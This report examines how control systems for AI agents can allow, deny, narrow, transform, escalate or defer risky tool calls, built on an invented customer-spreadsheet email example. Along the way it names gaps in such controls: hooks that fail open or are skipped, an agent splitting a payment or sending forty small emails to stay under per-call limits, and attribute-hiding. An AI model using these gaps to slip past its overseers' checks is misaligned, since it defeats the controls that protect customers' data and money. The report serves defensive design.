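# Narrowing or refusing risky AI actions: graceful degradation, denial and failing closed

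## What can a control system do with a risky action?

Graceful degradation, in the control of AI agents, means allowing a smaller or altered version of a risky action instead of the one the agent proposed. An AI agent is a program in which a language model receives a task and a set of software tools, then chooses which tools to use and with what inputs. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases and payment systems, where a wrong choice can expose private data or move money. One safeguard is a control system, software outside the model that checks each proposed action before it takes effect and returns a verdict. The two oldest verdicts are to allow the action and to refuse it. Designs for agents that offer something in between mostly date from 2025 and 2026, and many are proposals by a single author or vendor with little data to support them.

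### From a request to a tool call

A language model only produces text, so an application has to carry out actions such as sending an email. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To use one, the model replies with a structured block containing the tool's name and the inputs, called arguments. The application reads the block, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then calls another tool or finishes.

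This report uses one invented example from here on. A company uses an agent for customer support, and an employee asks it to send an outside contractor what she needs to phone 300 customers whose deliveries are late. The agent queries the customer database and gets back 4,000 records with 12 columns each, including home addresses and dates of birth. It then proposes a second call, to the email tool, with the contractor's address, a short message and the whole spreadsheet attached. The proposed call is only text until the application acts on it, so a control system can still step in before anything leaves the company.

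A control system cannot safely rely on the model to notice a risky action. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for such systems, argues that the model reads web pages, documents and tool results that may contain an attacker's instructions. A safeguard that depends on the model behaving well fails when the model is fooled or wrong. The tool call is easier to check than the reasoning behind it, since it is a concrete request with named fields. Giving the agent a chance to reconsider does not solve this either, because methods for self-critique and revision do not by themselves check a call against a policy before it runs (*Think Before You Act*, 2026).

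The timing of the check matters because some effects cannot be undone. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists seven points in an agent's loop where a system can check an action, from forming a plan to sealing the audit record. At one of them, "action commit", the call crosses the system's boundary and starts to have outside effects. Before then, the system can stop the action without having to reverse any outside effects. Afterwards it has to reverse them, and it cannot recall an email that the recipient has already opened. Tallam argues for this scheme but does not prove it, and the paper's measurements cover only the policy engine, without a live agent.

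Tallam acknowledges that a check made at the last moment has less information about what the agent was trying to achieve. An earlier check on the database query could also have kept the agent from receiving the columns it didn't need. But a check made when the agent selects a tool would show only that a support agent was about to use email, as it does all day, because the outside address and the 4,000 rows appear in the tool's arguments.

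Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a control point of this kind. Users can attach their own programs, called hooks, that run after the model has written the arguments for a tool call and before the call goes ahead. These hooks run only on tool calls, though. If a user mentions a file in the prompt with an @ sign, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so the hooks don't run. Tools that execute on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, pose a similar difficulty for application developers, because the operation has usually finished by the time the application receives the response, which is too late for the application to block it.

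### Six verdicts on one email

The spreadsheet email could meet any of these fates:

| Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|
| Allow | The email goes out as proposed, with 4,000 records and 12 columns. |
| Deny | No email goes out, and no part of the spreadsheet reaches the contractor. |
| Narrow | The email goes out with the 300 relevant records and three columns: name, phone number and order number. |
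| Transform | The control system saves the email as a draft in the employee's mailbox and sends nothing. |
| Escalate | The email waits until a person with the right authority approves or rejects it. |
| Defer | The email waits until a missing fact arrives, such as confirmation that the contractor has signed a confidentiality agreement. |

Narrowing carries out the same kind of action with less reach, such as fewer records or recipients, weaker permissions, less money or a shorter time. Here the contractor receives 900 cells of data instead of the 48,000 the agent proposed, and she can still make her calls. The control system needs a rule for which rows and columns to drop, but it may lack data on which deliveries are late. Transformation replaces the action or its arguments with something different. For example, saving a message as a draft instead of sending it is a transformation, even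 if the wording stays the same. The exact line between narrowing and transformation depends on a formal definition of "narrower".

Escalation and deferral both hold the email, but an escalated email waits for somebody's judgment, while a deferred one can go out without review as soon as the signed agreement appears in the right database. Errico defines deferral more loosely, so human oversight can also release the action.

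Denials also vary in severity. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow required procedures, defines a hard stop that blocks the call and ends the whole run. Its milder settings block only that call and return an error or a warning so that the agent can correct itself. Under one of these milder settings, repeated blocked attempts eventually trigger the hard stop. After a mild block, a support agent might try again with a smaller spreadsheet. That is a new proposal from the model following a denial, and the control system has to check it from the beginning, even though the exchange can look like narrowing from the outside.

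Designs label these responses differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Tallam uses "narrow" for removing permissions from the agent and "modify" for rewriting the action, so cutting nine columns from the attachment would be "modify", as it would for Errico. A Claude Code hook would make the same cut by returning rewritten arguments along with its decision. All three are narrowing in the sense used here, because less data goes out. *Springdrift* (2026), a design for a long-running agent, also has a "modify" verdict, but it sends the output back for the agent to revise. Tallam's list also includes "rollback", which undoes steps that have already run, so it can't be applied to an action still waiting for approval.

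*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, a September 2026 paper on controlling what agents do after installing add-ons, reviewed published descriptions of commercial products that monitor running agents. In those descriptions, an action either proceeds or raises an alert and waits for a human. Claude Code's hooks offer allow, deny, ask (which puts the question to the user) and defer, and can also rewrite the action's arguments. When several hooks disagree, deny takes precedence over defer, defer over ask, and ask over allow. Rewriting has no rank in that order.

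Denying an action can sometimes help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) measured a case in which fixed checks just before execution raised the share of tasks that agents completed, because the blocked action would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to complete. The usual objection to denial is that it throws away useful work, and Tallam writes that indiscriminate blocking destroys an agent's utility. Refusing the spreadsheet email could also help if the agent then built the list the employee had asked for, but if the agent gave up, 300 customers would get no phone call.

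### A risky action and a broken checker

So far, the control system has worked as intended. It has read the attachment, found dates of birth and an outside address, and matched both against a rule. Suppose instead that the separate service it uses to label columns as personal data has timed out. The control system now cannot determine whether the email is dangerous. The same timeout would affect an email that sends one order number to a colleague, so it provides no evidence about the risk of either email.

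When a system cannot complete its check, it fails closed if it blocks the action and fails open if it lets the action through. A fail-closed block and a denial look the same to the employee, because the contractor gets nothing in either case, but they call for different responses. After a denial, resending the same email should produce the same refusal, so somebody has to change the email or the rule. If the block was caused by an outage of the labelling service, the same email may be acceptable once the service is back.

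Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open. If a hook crashes or times out before a tool call, the call normally continues to any remaining permission checks, and Anthropic warns that a hook with a mistyped file path never runs. Exit code 1, the conventional Unix signal for failure, does not block the call unless the hook has also printed a valid decision to block it, but exit code 2 does. Failing open is a sensible default for a hook that tidies code formatting but a poor one for a hook that guards customer data. Users can change this by setting a hook's failure option to "block". Tallam's architecture has the reverse default, so an action does not proceed if any component that must confirm it reports a failure. Choosing the right default for each kind of failure requires detailed rules, which are harder to write when the control system must also compute a smaller action.

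### Fail-safe defaults

The case for failing closed goes back to a principle about access to files. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" among its design principles for computer security and credits the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. The principle bases access on permission rather than exclusion, so nobody has access unless they meet the conditions in the system's rules.

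The difference shows up in cases that no rule-writer thought of. The contractor registered her domain last week, so it would not be on a list of either forbidden or approved email domains. If the company blocks only forbidden domains, the spreadsheet goes out, whereas allowing only approved domains would stop it. Saltzer and Schroeder add that faults are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission, because it tends to fail by refusing people who should have access, and they complain. A faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let in people it should keep out, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

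Tallam cites fail-safe defaults as the basis for failing closed, which is a natural extension of the original principle. The 1975 principle covers cases where no rule exists or the mechanism contains a design error. Saltzer and Schroeder treat the failure of individual components separately, as a matter of "reliability" or "integrity". They also count "unauthorized denial of use" as a security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information. This is a reason not to fail closed in every case, since an attacker who can crash the labelling service of a fail-closed system can stop every email the support agent tries to send.

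The safe default also depends on which harm is being considered. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. If the door were locked in both directions, it would keep thieves out but could trap people in a fire. The choice is easy for the spreadsheet because a late phone call does far less damage than a leak of 4,000 people's details. An agent that pages hospital doctors would need a different default, because a late page could harm a patient.

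### What "degrade" means

The word "degrade" has no settled meaning in this field and is used for quite different behaviour. In reliability engineering, a system degrades gracefully when it keeps running with reduced function after a fault, as when a video service drops to a lower resolution because a server has failed. Some writers on agent control use the word when a fault-free system takes a smaller action because the full one is too risky, such as sending three columns of data instead of 12.

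The third use is deferral. In *Design DEGRADE (Defer) and Your Agent Becomes “Operations”*, the developer kanaria007 proposes three verdicts, ACCEPT, REJECT and DEGRADE. REJECT is for confirmed rule violations. DEGRADE stops the action when something needed for a decision is missing. It returns a machine-readable list of what is missing and who is responsible for supplying it, along with a token for resuming the same case later. In the spreadsheet example, this DEGRADE would send the contractor nothing. It covers a missing approval and a service that is down, so the same label applies to an undecided risk and a broken checker.

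From here on, graceful degradation means only narrowing and transformation. Examples are the spreadsheet email with three columns and the unsent draft. An email that waits for a signature is a deferral, and one that stops because the labelling service timed out is a case of failing closed.

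## What makes one action a narrower version of another?

The three-column email is plainly smaller than the one the agent proposed, but a control system needs a test that software can apply. One usable test compares what the two versions can do. Let E(a) be the set of effects that an action a can have, and P(a) the set of permissions it needs. A replacement b is then a narrower version of a when two conditions hold:

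- E(b) ⊆ E(a): everything b can cause, a could have caused too.
- P(b) ⊆ P(a): b needs no permission that a did not need.

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to", so the relation also holds when the two effect sets are equal. For b to be narrower than a, it must also leave out at least one of a's effects.

### Testing the spreadsheet email

A convenient unit of effect here is one cell of data reaching the contractor, such as one customer's date of birth. The proposed email has 48,000 of these effects, plus the arrival of a message in her inbox. Three possible replacements compare with it as follows:

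| Replacement | Cells the contractor receives | New effects | New permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns instead of 12 | 8,000 | None | None | Narrower |
| 100 rows instead of 4,000 | 1,200 | None | None | Narrower |
| A draft instead of a sent email | 0 | A draft in the employee's mailbox | Possibly, to write drafts | Transformation |

The two-column and 100-row emails are both narrower than the original, but neither is narrower than the other. They share only 200 cells, and each contains data the other lacks. A control system can therefore use the test to confirm that both are acceptable narrowings, but not to choose between them.

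The draft discloses nothing to the contractor, but it fails the test because sending the email would not have put an unsent draft in the employee's mailbox. That makes it a transformation. The difference matters in practice because the draft still holds all 48,000 cells, and anyone who opens it can send them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe a software layer that limits an agent to what the user's current request calls for. They count a draft that goes beyond the request as "unsafe accepted authority", even if nobody sends it. In their end-to-end trials with language models, the combined system completed no unsafe actions but accepted unsafe authority at rates between 0.09 and 0.27, all of it in drafts that never ran.

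The permission condition matters when a smaller action needs a permission that the original did not. To cut the spreadsheet down to the 300 late deliveries, software has to look up which deliveries are late. Suppose the agent's credentials cover the customer database and email, but not the shipping system. An email that queries the shipping system as it is sent would disclose less to the contractor than the original, but it would not count as narrower because it would need the additional permission to access that system.

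The test's result also depends on how finely the control system lists effects. If its only entry is "customer data leaves the company", the 12-column and two-column emails have identical effects, so the two-column version doesn't count as narrower. Listing individual cells fixes this, but it makes some sensible substitutions count as transformations. For example, the control system could replace each phone number with a code that the company's dialling service turns into a call. The contractor would learn less, but the change would count as a transformation because the codes weren't in the original spreadsheet.

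E(a) is also a prediction, because the control system has to compute it before the action runs. Zhu and Wang use a conservative estimate, meaning one that should include everything the call might do. It can come from the tool's input format, its description, guarantees from the code that connects the tool, or a trial run. The real effect must stay within this estimate. If an email tool quietly copies every attachment to a shared archive and the estimate omits this, a replacement can pass the test and still have effects nobody expected. Zhu and Wang's formal results do not establish that the estimates are accurate, so they require developers to ensure this and test it.

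Under this definition, denial would count as the narrowest version of any action, because a denied action has no effects and the empty set is a subset of every set. But a narrower version must still be the same kind of action, and the subset test alone cannot determine how much of the original it must keep.

### Removing permissions and rewriting actions

A control system can narrow the agent's permissions, with Tallam's Narrow, or the action itself, with Modify. Narrow takes the current state of the agent's run and a list of capabilities, and removes those capabilities from the set the agent holds. The run continues, and later checks use the smaller set. For this to work, the software running the agent must be able to change the agent's permissions partway through a task, and every system that enforces those permissions must receive the change. In Tallam's worked example, an agent reads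 a finance report and then loses the capability to write to external locations. The identity system carries out the decision by issuing short-lived credentials without that capability.

Modify takes the current state, the proposed action a and a rewriting function r, and replaces a with a new action r(a). The agent then reasons from the new version as if it were the original, which raises a question about disclosure. Modify can rewrite a plan, a search query, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's response, but the agent's software must give the control system a point at which to make each substitution. Tallam considers this straightforward for plans and arguments in systems that separate planning from execution. Search queries and responses need their own hooks.

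In the spreadsheet example, Tallam's decision procedure would first discard the agent's expired capabilities. If the agent then lacked the capability to email outsiders, the procedure would pause the action indefinitely, which is Tallam's form of denial. Suppose instead that the agent has the capability, but with the constraint that attachments must not contain dates of birth. The email breaks that constraint, so the company's policy determines whether the response is Modify, Narrow, a pause or escalation.

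Modify can delete nine columns from the attachment and let the email go out. Narrow helps little at this stage, because removing the capability to email outsiders would block the message, while removing some other capability would leave the attachment unchanged. Narrow would have been more useful at the database query, where it could have limited the agent's credentials to three columns.

Narrow also guarantees that the result is a subset of the capabilities the agent had, because it can only take capabilities away. Tallam's definition of Modify puts no restriction on r, so the same operation that deletes nine columns could also change the recipient's address. One of Tallam's examples replaces a sensitive identifier with a token, which is a transformation if the token counts as a new effect. A control system that uses Modify to narrow actions should therefore compare the rewritten action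 with the original before letting it run.

Tallam describes the list of six operations (pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback) as complete, meaning that it covers every decision an agent-control system needs. Tallam argues that the list covers the interventions found in deployed systems and recent security papers, but says that this is not a formal proof, which would need a settled formal model of agents' actions and the threats they face. Completeness is also less informative because Modify accepts any rewriting function, so almost any change to an action can count as a case of it.

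### Permissions that can only shrink

Narrow is based on an older idea from operating-systems research. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use that resource in certain ways. In the designs that Tallam draws on, a holder can pass on a weaker copy of a capability, but never a stronger one. Security researchers call this attenuation.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) turned attenuation into a practical credential for web services. A macaroon lets whoever holds it make a request as long as every condition attached to it, called a caveat, is true. In one example, a storage service issues a macaroon for all of its data, which it keeps in numbered chunks. Without contacting the service, the holder adds a caveat limiting access to chunks 100 to 500, then another allowing only reads.

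What stops the next holder from deleting a caveat is a chain of signatures. The chain uses HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Each signature serves as the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(service's secret key, macaroon's identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "chunks 100 to 500")
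s2 = HMAC(s1, "read only")
```

The final macaroon carries its identifier, both caveats and s2, but not s0 or s1. The holder can add another caveat using s2 as the key. Removing "read only" would require s1, which the holder cannot work out from s2. When a request arrives, the storage service recomputes the chain from its secret key and checks that the final value matches the one in the macaroon and that the request meets every caveat. López-Alt (2013) studied the scheme formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, and Birgisson and colleagues credit her with complete security proofs for three versions of it.

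Caveats can only restrict access because the service requires all of them to hold. If one caveat expires the macaroon today and somebody adds another that expires it next year, the macaroon still expires today. Each added caveat therefore permits the same requests as before or fewer. A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the company could block the contractor's access until its contracts system confirms that she has signed her confidentiality agreement.

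Birgisson and colleagues write that the only real advantages of macaroons over older certificate systems that support similar delegation are efficiency and ease of adoption. A disadvantage is that only the service that issued an HMAC-based macaroon can verify it.

Tallam applies attenuation to chains of people and agents. If Kᵢ is the set of capabilities at step i, each delegation must satisfy Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ. Suppose the support employee can read customer records, email outsiders and issue refunds. She gives the agent the first two capabilities, and the agent gives a separate mailing agent only the capability to email outsiders. The mailing agent's authority is the intersection of all three sets, so it cannot read records or issue refunds. A rule allowing it to issue refunds would be rejected as malformed before any request arrived. Capabilities also carry expiry times, which a delegation can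 shorten but not extend.

Tallam tested a reference implementation on 5,000 randomly generated chains of up to six steps. The computed authority matched the intersection every time, and the program rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a capability the giver lacked. Tallam reports no comparable test of whether Modify's output is smaller than its input.

Attenuation has two limits that matter for graceful degradation. First, attenuating a credential leaves stronger copies valid, so giving an agent a narrower credential achieves nothing if the agent keeps the original. Second, a weaker credential doesn't make the agent's request smaller. If the agent asks for 4,000 records with a macaroon that allows 300, the service refuses the request, and somebody still has to write one that fits.

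### Why extra conditions cannot grant permission

When a company adds a new layer of checks to an access policy it already trusts, a mistake in the new layer could let through something the old policy would have blocked. Zhu and Wang show how to rule this out.

Their layer sits on top of a gateway that enforces a base policy, meaning what the agent's credentials allow it to do in general. For each user request, the layer creates a short-lived certificate that records what kinds of action the request calls for, on which data and with what limits. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate allows reading and summarizing but not exporting, even though the agent's credentials permit exports. The layer hides the export tool from the model and blocks any attempt to call it by name.

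A language model may help to write the certificate, and it may be wrong or fall for an attacker's instructions. The design tolerates this because of how the layer combines its checks. For a tool call x and a certificate C, slightly simplified, the rule is:

Accept(x) = Base(x) AND Valid(C) AND Consistent(C, x)

An AND is true only when all its parts are true, so if the system accepts x, the base policy must have allowed x. This is the paper's non-expansion proposition. A corrupted certificate can make the system too strict, or fail to make it stricter, but it cannot authorize anything the base policy denied. The result assumes that every call passes through the gateway, and it doesn't rule out harmful actions that the base policy allows.

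The non-expansion proposition is also a weaker guarantee than it may first appear. Suppose the company's base policy allows the support agent to email customer records to approved contractors, and the contractor is approved. The employee asks the agent to send the contractor what she needs, and the resulting certificate says "send customer records to this contractor". Sending the full spreadsheet satisfies both the base policy and the certificate, so the proposition still holds even though all 48,000 cells go out.

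To guarantee that an action stays within the user's request, Zhu and Wang must also assume that the certificate is at least as strict as an independently written description of what the request permits, and that the tool's real effects stay within the estimate. They identify the precision of certificates as the main remaining limitation in their results. One fix they tested removed the unsafe drafts but also substantially reduced the amount of useful work done.

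Non-expansion does not cover rewriting either. The proposition concerns one call with fixed arguments, so the base policy's approval does not carry over if the control system changes the arguments. Suppose a company rule says that any customer list sent outside must include the column marking people who have asked not to be phoned. The original spreadsheet has that column, but the two-column version omits it and so breaks the rule, even though it passes the subset test. Zhu and Wang's formal model excludes such rules by requiring effect rules to be "downward closed", meaning that a rule that accepts an effect must also accept every smaller effect. Real policies may not have that property, so a control system should check a rewritten action against the whole policy again.

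When a call exceeds the certificate, their own system in its enforcing mode denies it or asks for clarification. It does not try to repair the call, for example by quietly turning it into a draft. It never immediately runs calls that are high-risk or whose effects it cannot bound. The narrowing happens beforehand, in the list of tools and the limits on their use.

### Degradation as a weaker requirement

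Engineers who build physical systems define graceful degradation differently, and confusing their definition with narrowing could make a control system less safe. Chu, Garlan and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, treat degradation as temporarily weakening a requirement that the system can no longer meet. Their example is an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline, which normally has to find the pipeline again within 5 seconds of losing sight of it. In murky water the limit can rise to 15 seconds, which lets the vehicle descend more slowly and safely. The 5-second limit returns when visibility improves.

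A requirement q′ is weaker than q if every behaviour that satisfies q also satisfies q′. This can be written B(q) ⊆ B(q′), where B(q) is the set of behaviours that satisfy q. For example, regaining sight of the pipeline after 4 seconds meets both limits, but regaining it after 12 seconds meets only the weaker one. Weakening a requirement enlarges the set of permitted behaviours, so the inclusion runs in the opposite direction from narrowing, which shrinks an action's set of possible effects.

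The employee's task might weaken from "send the contractor the customer spreadsheet" to "send her at least the names and phone numbers she needs". More emails satisfy the second version, including some with far fewer effects than sending the whole spreadsheet, and the control system can choose one of those. The rule against sending dates of birth to outsiders stays the same. Weakening that rule, say to "no more than 100 dates of birth", would also permit more behaviours, but the additional ones would leak customers' data. A control system can therefore use this definition for what the user wants done, but should not apply it to the policy that protects customers.

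Unlike the subset test, the requirements approach also measures how much the system gives up. In another example from Chu, Garlan and colleagues, the vehicle's engine should provide more than 100 newtons of thrust, but its output drops from 110 to 80. That is 20 below the original threshold and 10 above a weaker threshold of 70, so the degree of weakening is 30. Their software looks for the smallest weakening that the vehicle can satisfy. An equivalent for agents would choose the permitted email that gives up the least of the task. However, thrust is measured in newtons, and there is no obvious unit for how much of "what she needs" an email provides.

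Setting a minimum is easier. The vehicle's designers decide in advance that anything slower than 15 seconds is unacceptable, and the software never relaxes the requirement past that point. For the support agent, the minimum could be a name and phone number for each of the 300 customers with late deliveries. The two-column email meets this minimum if it contains names and phone numbers, but the 100-row email cannot, because it leaves out at least 200 of the people the contractor has to phone. An email with no attachment would pass the subset test but fall below the minimum, so the control system should treat it as a denial.

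## When does a narrower action carry less risk?

Removing some of an action's effects lowers its risk only if harm grows with those effects. Let D(S) be the expected harm from a set of effects S. Then D(S) ≤ D(T) must hold whenever S ⊆ T, meaning that a smaller set never does more harm than a larger one that contains it. Leaks of personal data usually meet this condition, since a thief can do less with 300 dates of birth than with 4,000.

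The condition fails when one effect of an action protects against another. For example, without the column marking customers who have asked not to be phoned, the contractor will phone them. Even when the condition holds, narrowing may barely reduce the risk. Deleting an "age" column from the spreadsheet would remove 4,000 cells, but anyone could work out the ages from the dates of birth.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, splits risk into three factors:

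Risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × exposure

Exposure is the range of people or assets the action affects. The formula is a simplification, and a full calculation would add up the expected harm across every relevant scenario. Cutting the spreadsheet from 4,000 customers to 300 divides exposure by about 13, but risk falls by the same factor only if probability and severity stay the same. If one of the 300 is hiding from a violent former partner, her phone number may account for most of the harm, and removing the other 3,700 customers would hardly reduce it.

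### Value minus expected harm

A control system can compare its options by estimating the value of each, subtracting the expected harm and other drawbacks, and picking the option with the highest result. The numbers below are invented, with the value of the full spreadsheet set at 100. The narrowed version is worth less because it omits the addresses, which the contractor could have used to rearrange deliveries.

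| Option | Value | Expected harm and other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the full spreadsheet | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| Send the narrowed version | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Escalate to a reviewer | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Deny | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Escalation comes out below narrowing here because the reviewer's time costs money and the phone calls start a day late.

These figures assume that the narrowing works as intended. Suppose there is a probability q that it misses something, and that a miss causes a further harm of 200. For example, support staff may have typed door codes into the name field, which the control system treats as harmless. The result for the narrowed email is then 40 − 200q, and it beats denial only while

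40 − 200q > −10, or q < 25 percent.

The narrowed email beats escalation only while q is below 10 percent. If q is 15 percent, it scores 10, so the control system should escalate to a reviewer. If no reviewer can look at it in time, sending the narrowed email is still better than sending nothing.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a similar rule for LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut estimated the probability p that a user reading an email wanted to schedule something. The expected value of acting was p × u(wanted) + (1 − p) × u(unwanted), where u is the value of each outcome. Horvitz compared this with the equivalent sums for asking the user and for doing nothing, which gave two thresholds for p. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two and acted above the higher one. The thresholds also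 depend on the stakes. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should need a higher probability before opening one.

Horvitz also recommended that an unsure assistant "doing less" should do it correctly. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened a view of the relevant week instead of guessing an appointment. This is an easy case for graceful degradation because the user can correct a wrong week with a few clicks, whereas the company cannot correct a wrong email to an outsider so easily.

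Real companies rarely have numbers like these. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for checking an agent's whole sequence of actions, leaves each organization to set the thresholds for passing, steering or blocking a step. Horvitz let users set LookOut's thresholds directly, but noted that any threshold implies a judgment about costs and benefits. A company that prefers narrowing to denial only when q is below 1 percent is acting as if a miss were a loss of 5,000 on the scale above.

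### When a miss would be catastrophic

If a miss causes further harm L and the other numbers stay the same, narrowing beats denial only when q < 50/L. The 50 is the difference between narrowing's result of 40 and denial's −10.

| Further harm from a miss (L) | Narrowing beats denial while q is below |
|---|---|
| 200 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |

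As the harm grows, the margin for error shrinks in proportion, and in the last row it is too small to check in practice. The company would need about 60,000 representative tests with no misses to be 95 percent confident that q is below 1 in 20,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Few companies will have that many realistic examples of a rare and dangerous action.

Attackers make the estimate even less reliable. A measured q is an average over the test cases, but an attacker who can edit customer records can search for a kind of entry that the control system fails to recognize, then use it every time.

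Expected harm may also be the wrong measure for losses this large. The company could survive many losses of 200, but a single loss of 1,000,000 might bankrupt it. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in risk management that puts avoiding ruin ahead of maximizing expected gain. On that view, the company should deny or escalate a potentially ruinous action even if narrowing it would have slightly lower expected harm. This argument is weaker when doing nothing could also be disastrous, as with the agent that pages hospital doctors.

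### Actions that must happen whole

Some actions are safe only if every part goes through. If a control system allows the withdrawal in a bank transfer but blocks the deposit, the result passes the subset test, but the money doesn't reach the second account. A security update might switch off an old login check and then switch on its replacement. Allowing only the first step would leave the system with no login check.

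The trading firm Knight Capital had an expensive accident of this kind in 2012. SiliconANGLE (2013) reported that a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed the firm's share orders. Those seven worked correctly, but orders sent to the eighth triggered an old function that Knight had left in the software. According to the SEC, the US markets regulator, a 2005 code change had made that function defective. The system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. No control system had narrowed the update, but the accident shows that a partial update can be far more dangerous than no update.

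The fix is to mark such actions as indivisible, so that the control system must allow, hold or refuse the whole action. Developers can help by giving the agent a single "transfer" tool instead of separate tools for withdrawals and deposits. Staged execution, which prepares and checks every step before any of them takes effect, can also help. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, lists staged execution alongside compensating actions, which reverse the completed steps if a later one fails. A compensating action could return the money to the first account, but the owner would be without it in the meantime.

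An indivisible action can still have a narrower version. A control system could safely reduce a transfer from $500 to $200, as long as it changes the withdrawal and the deposit together. The developer therefore has to specify which properties of an action the control system may reduce and which steps it must keep together.

### Removals that reverse the meaning

A shorter instruction can have larger effects. Suppose the support agent proposes to delete all accounts that have been inactive for two years, except those with unpaid refunds. If the control system removes the exception because it mentions payment data, the agent will delete those accounts too. Dropping a filter from a database query similarly broadens its results. Without the condition "late deliveries only", a query that should return 300 customers returns 4,000.

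The subset test can catch both mistakes only if the control system works out the effects of the rewritten call. Counting the call's arguments would make the more dangerous version look smaller. A dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out, can show how many records each version would affect. The control system should also be allowed to add or tighten filters, exceptions and limits, but never to remove them.

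Ordinary prose is harder to check. If the employee's message asks the contractor not to call before noon, deleting "not" sends her less text but tells her to do the opposite. A test that counts disclosed words would accept the edit as narrower. It is safer to leave the text of a message whole and narrow only structured parts, such as the rows of an attachment.

A related problem arises when the removed information describes the person making a request. In *PTaCL*, which presents a language for writing access policies, Crampton and Morisset (2011) give the example of a company A that lets its employees read a confidential file unless they also work for its competitor B. The policy denies a request that lists both employers but allows it if the employee leaves out B. Crampton and Morisset call this an attribute-hiding attack. A control system could cause the same failure by accident if it removed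 personal details from a request before checking it against the policy.

One repair is to make some information mandatory. The policy can reject any request for a confidential file that lists no employer, but an employee who works for both A and B can still list only A. A stronger repair is to require the policy to be monotonic. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) defines a policy as monotonic if removing information from a request never leads to a better decision. Such a policy can still be more lenient when an action has smaller effects.

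Software can check for this property. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) presents a tool that first searches for requests in which hiding information gains access, then searches for a mathematical proof that no such request exists. The paper demonstrates the tool on two simple policies. A company whose policy fails the check can look up the employer in its own records instead of relying on the request, and run the policy on the full request before removing anything.

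### Small actions that nobody can undo

Narrowing can reduce the size of a loss without making any of it recoverable. Deleting 40 customer records that have no backup is better than deleting 4,000, but those 40 still can't be recovered. Other actions have no useful smaller version. Posting a password publicly for one minute may do as much damage as leaving it up for a year.

*Think Before You Act* proposes that a person should confirm every irreversible action, even one that appears to comply with the rules. Taken literally, this would require a reviewer to confirm every email, even one that gives a colleague a single order number. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that approval gates add cost and slow the system down. A more practical rule would require approval only when the smallest useful version of the action is both irreversible and seriously harmful. *The Agent Operating System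 (AOS)* could support such a rule because its control policy takes risk and reversibility as separate inputs. The policy lets an action proceed with a warning if the remaining uncertainty is acceptable and the action is reversible.

Transforming these actions is often better than narrowing them. The control system could move all 4,000 records to a restricted archive for 30 days instead of deleting 40. This affects far more records than the narrowed deletion, but the company can restore any of them. In the decision rule, reversibility lowers the further harm from a miss, provided somebody notices the mistake within the 30 days. If no reversible substitute exists, the control system should escalate the action or deny it.

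### Forty small emails

A limit on each call does not limit the total. If the control system allows at most 100 rows per email, the agent can still disclose all 4,000 rows by sending 40 emails, each narrower than the original. It might do this without malice, sending the rest to be helpful after seeing that the first email contained only 100 customers.

Tallam argues that agents need checks that account for earlier actions in the session, since a series of permitted actions can add up to a data leak. Many existing policy engines cannot catch such a leak because they judge each request independently. A control system that tracks the session could block an email to an outside address because the agent had read confidential material earlier, even if it would normally allow the same email.

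*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a test of this idea with payments. The agent tries to get around a spending limit by splitting a payment, for example into two transfers of 300. Software outside the model extracts the amounts, adds them up and blocks the transfer that would take the total over the limit. In this test, the model cannot attach an explanation, such as a claim that the second transfer is unrelated to the first.

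A session therefore needs a limit on its total as well as on each step. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up an agent's bill, tests both kinds of limit. Its strictest setting allows 8,000 tokens (small chunks of text) per turn and 20,000 per session, so three turns at the maximum would exceed the session limit. It also caps tool calls at two per turn and ten in total. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, likewise recommends separate limits on each call, the session and turns, because none of the three implies the others.

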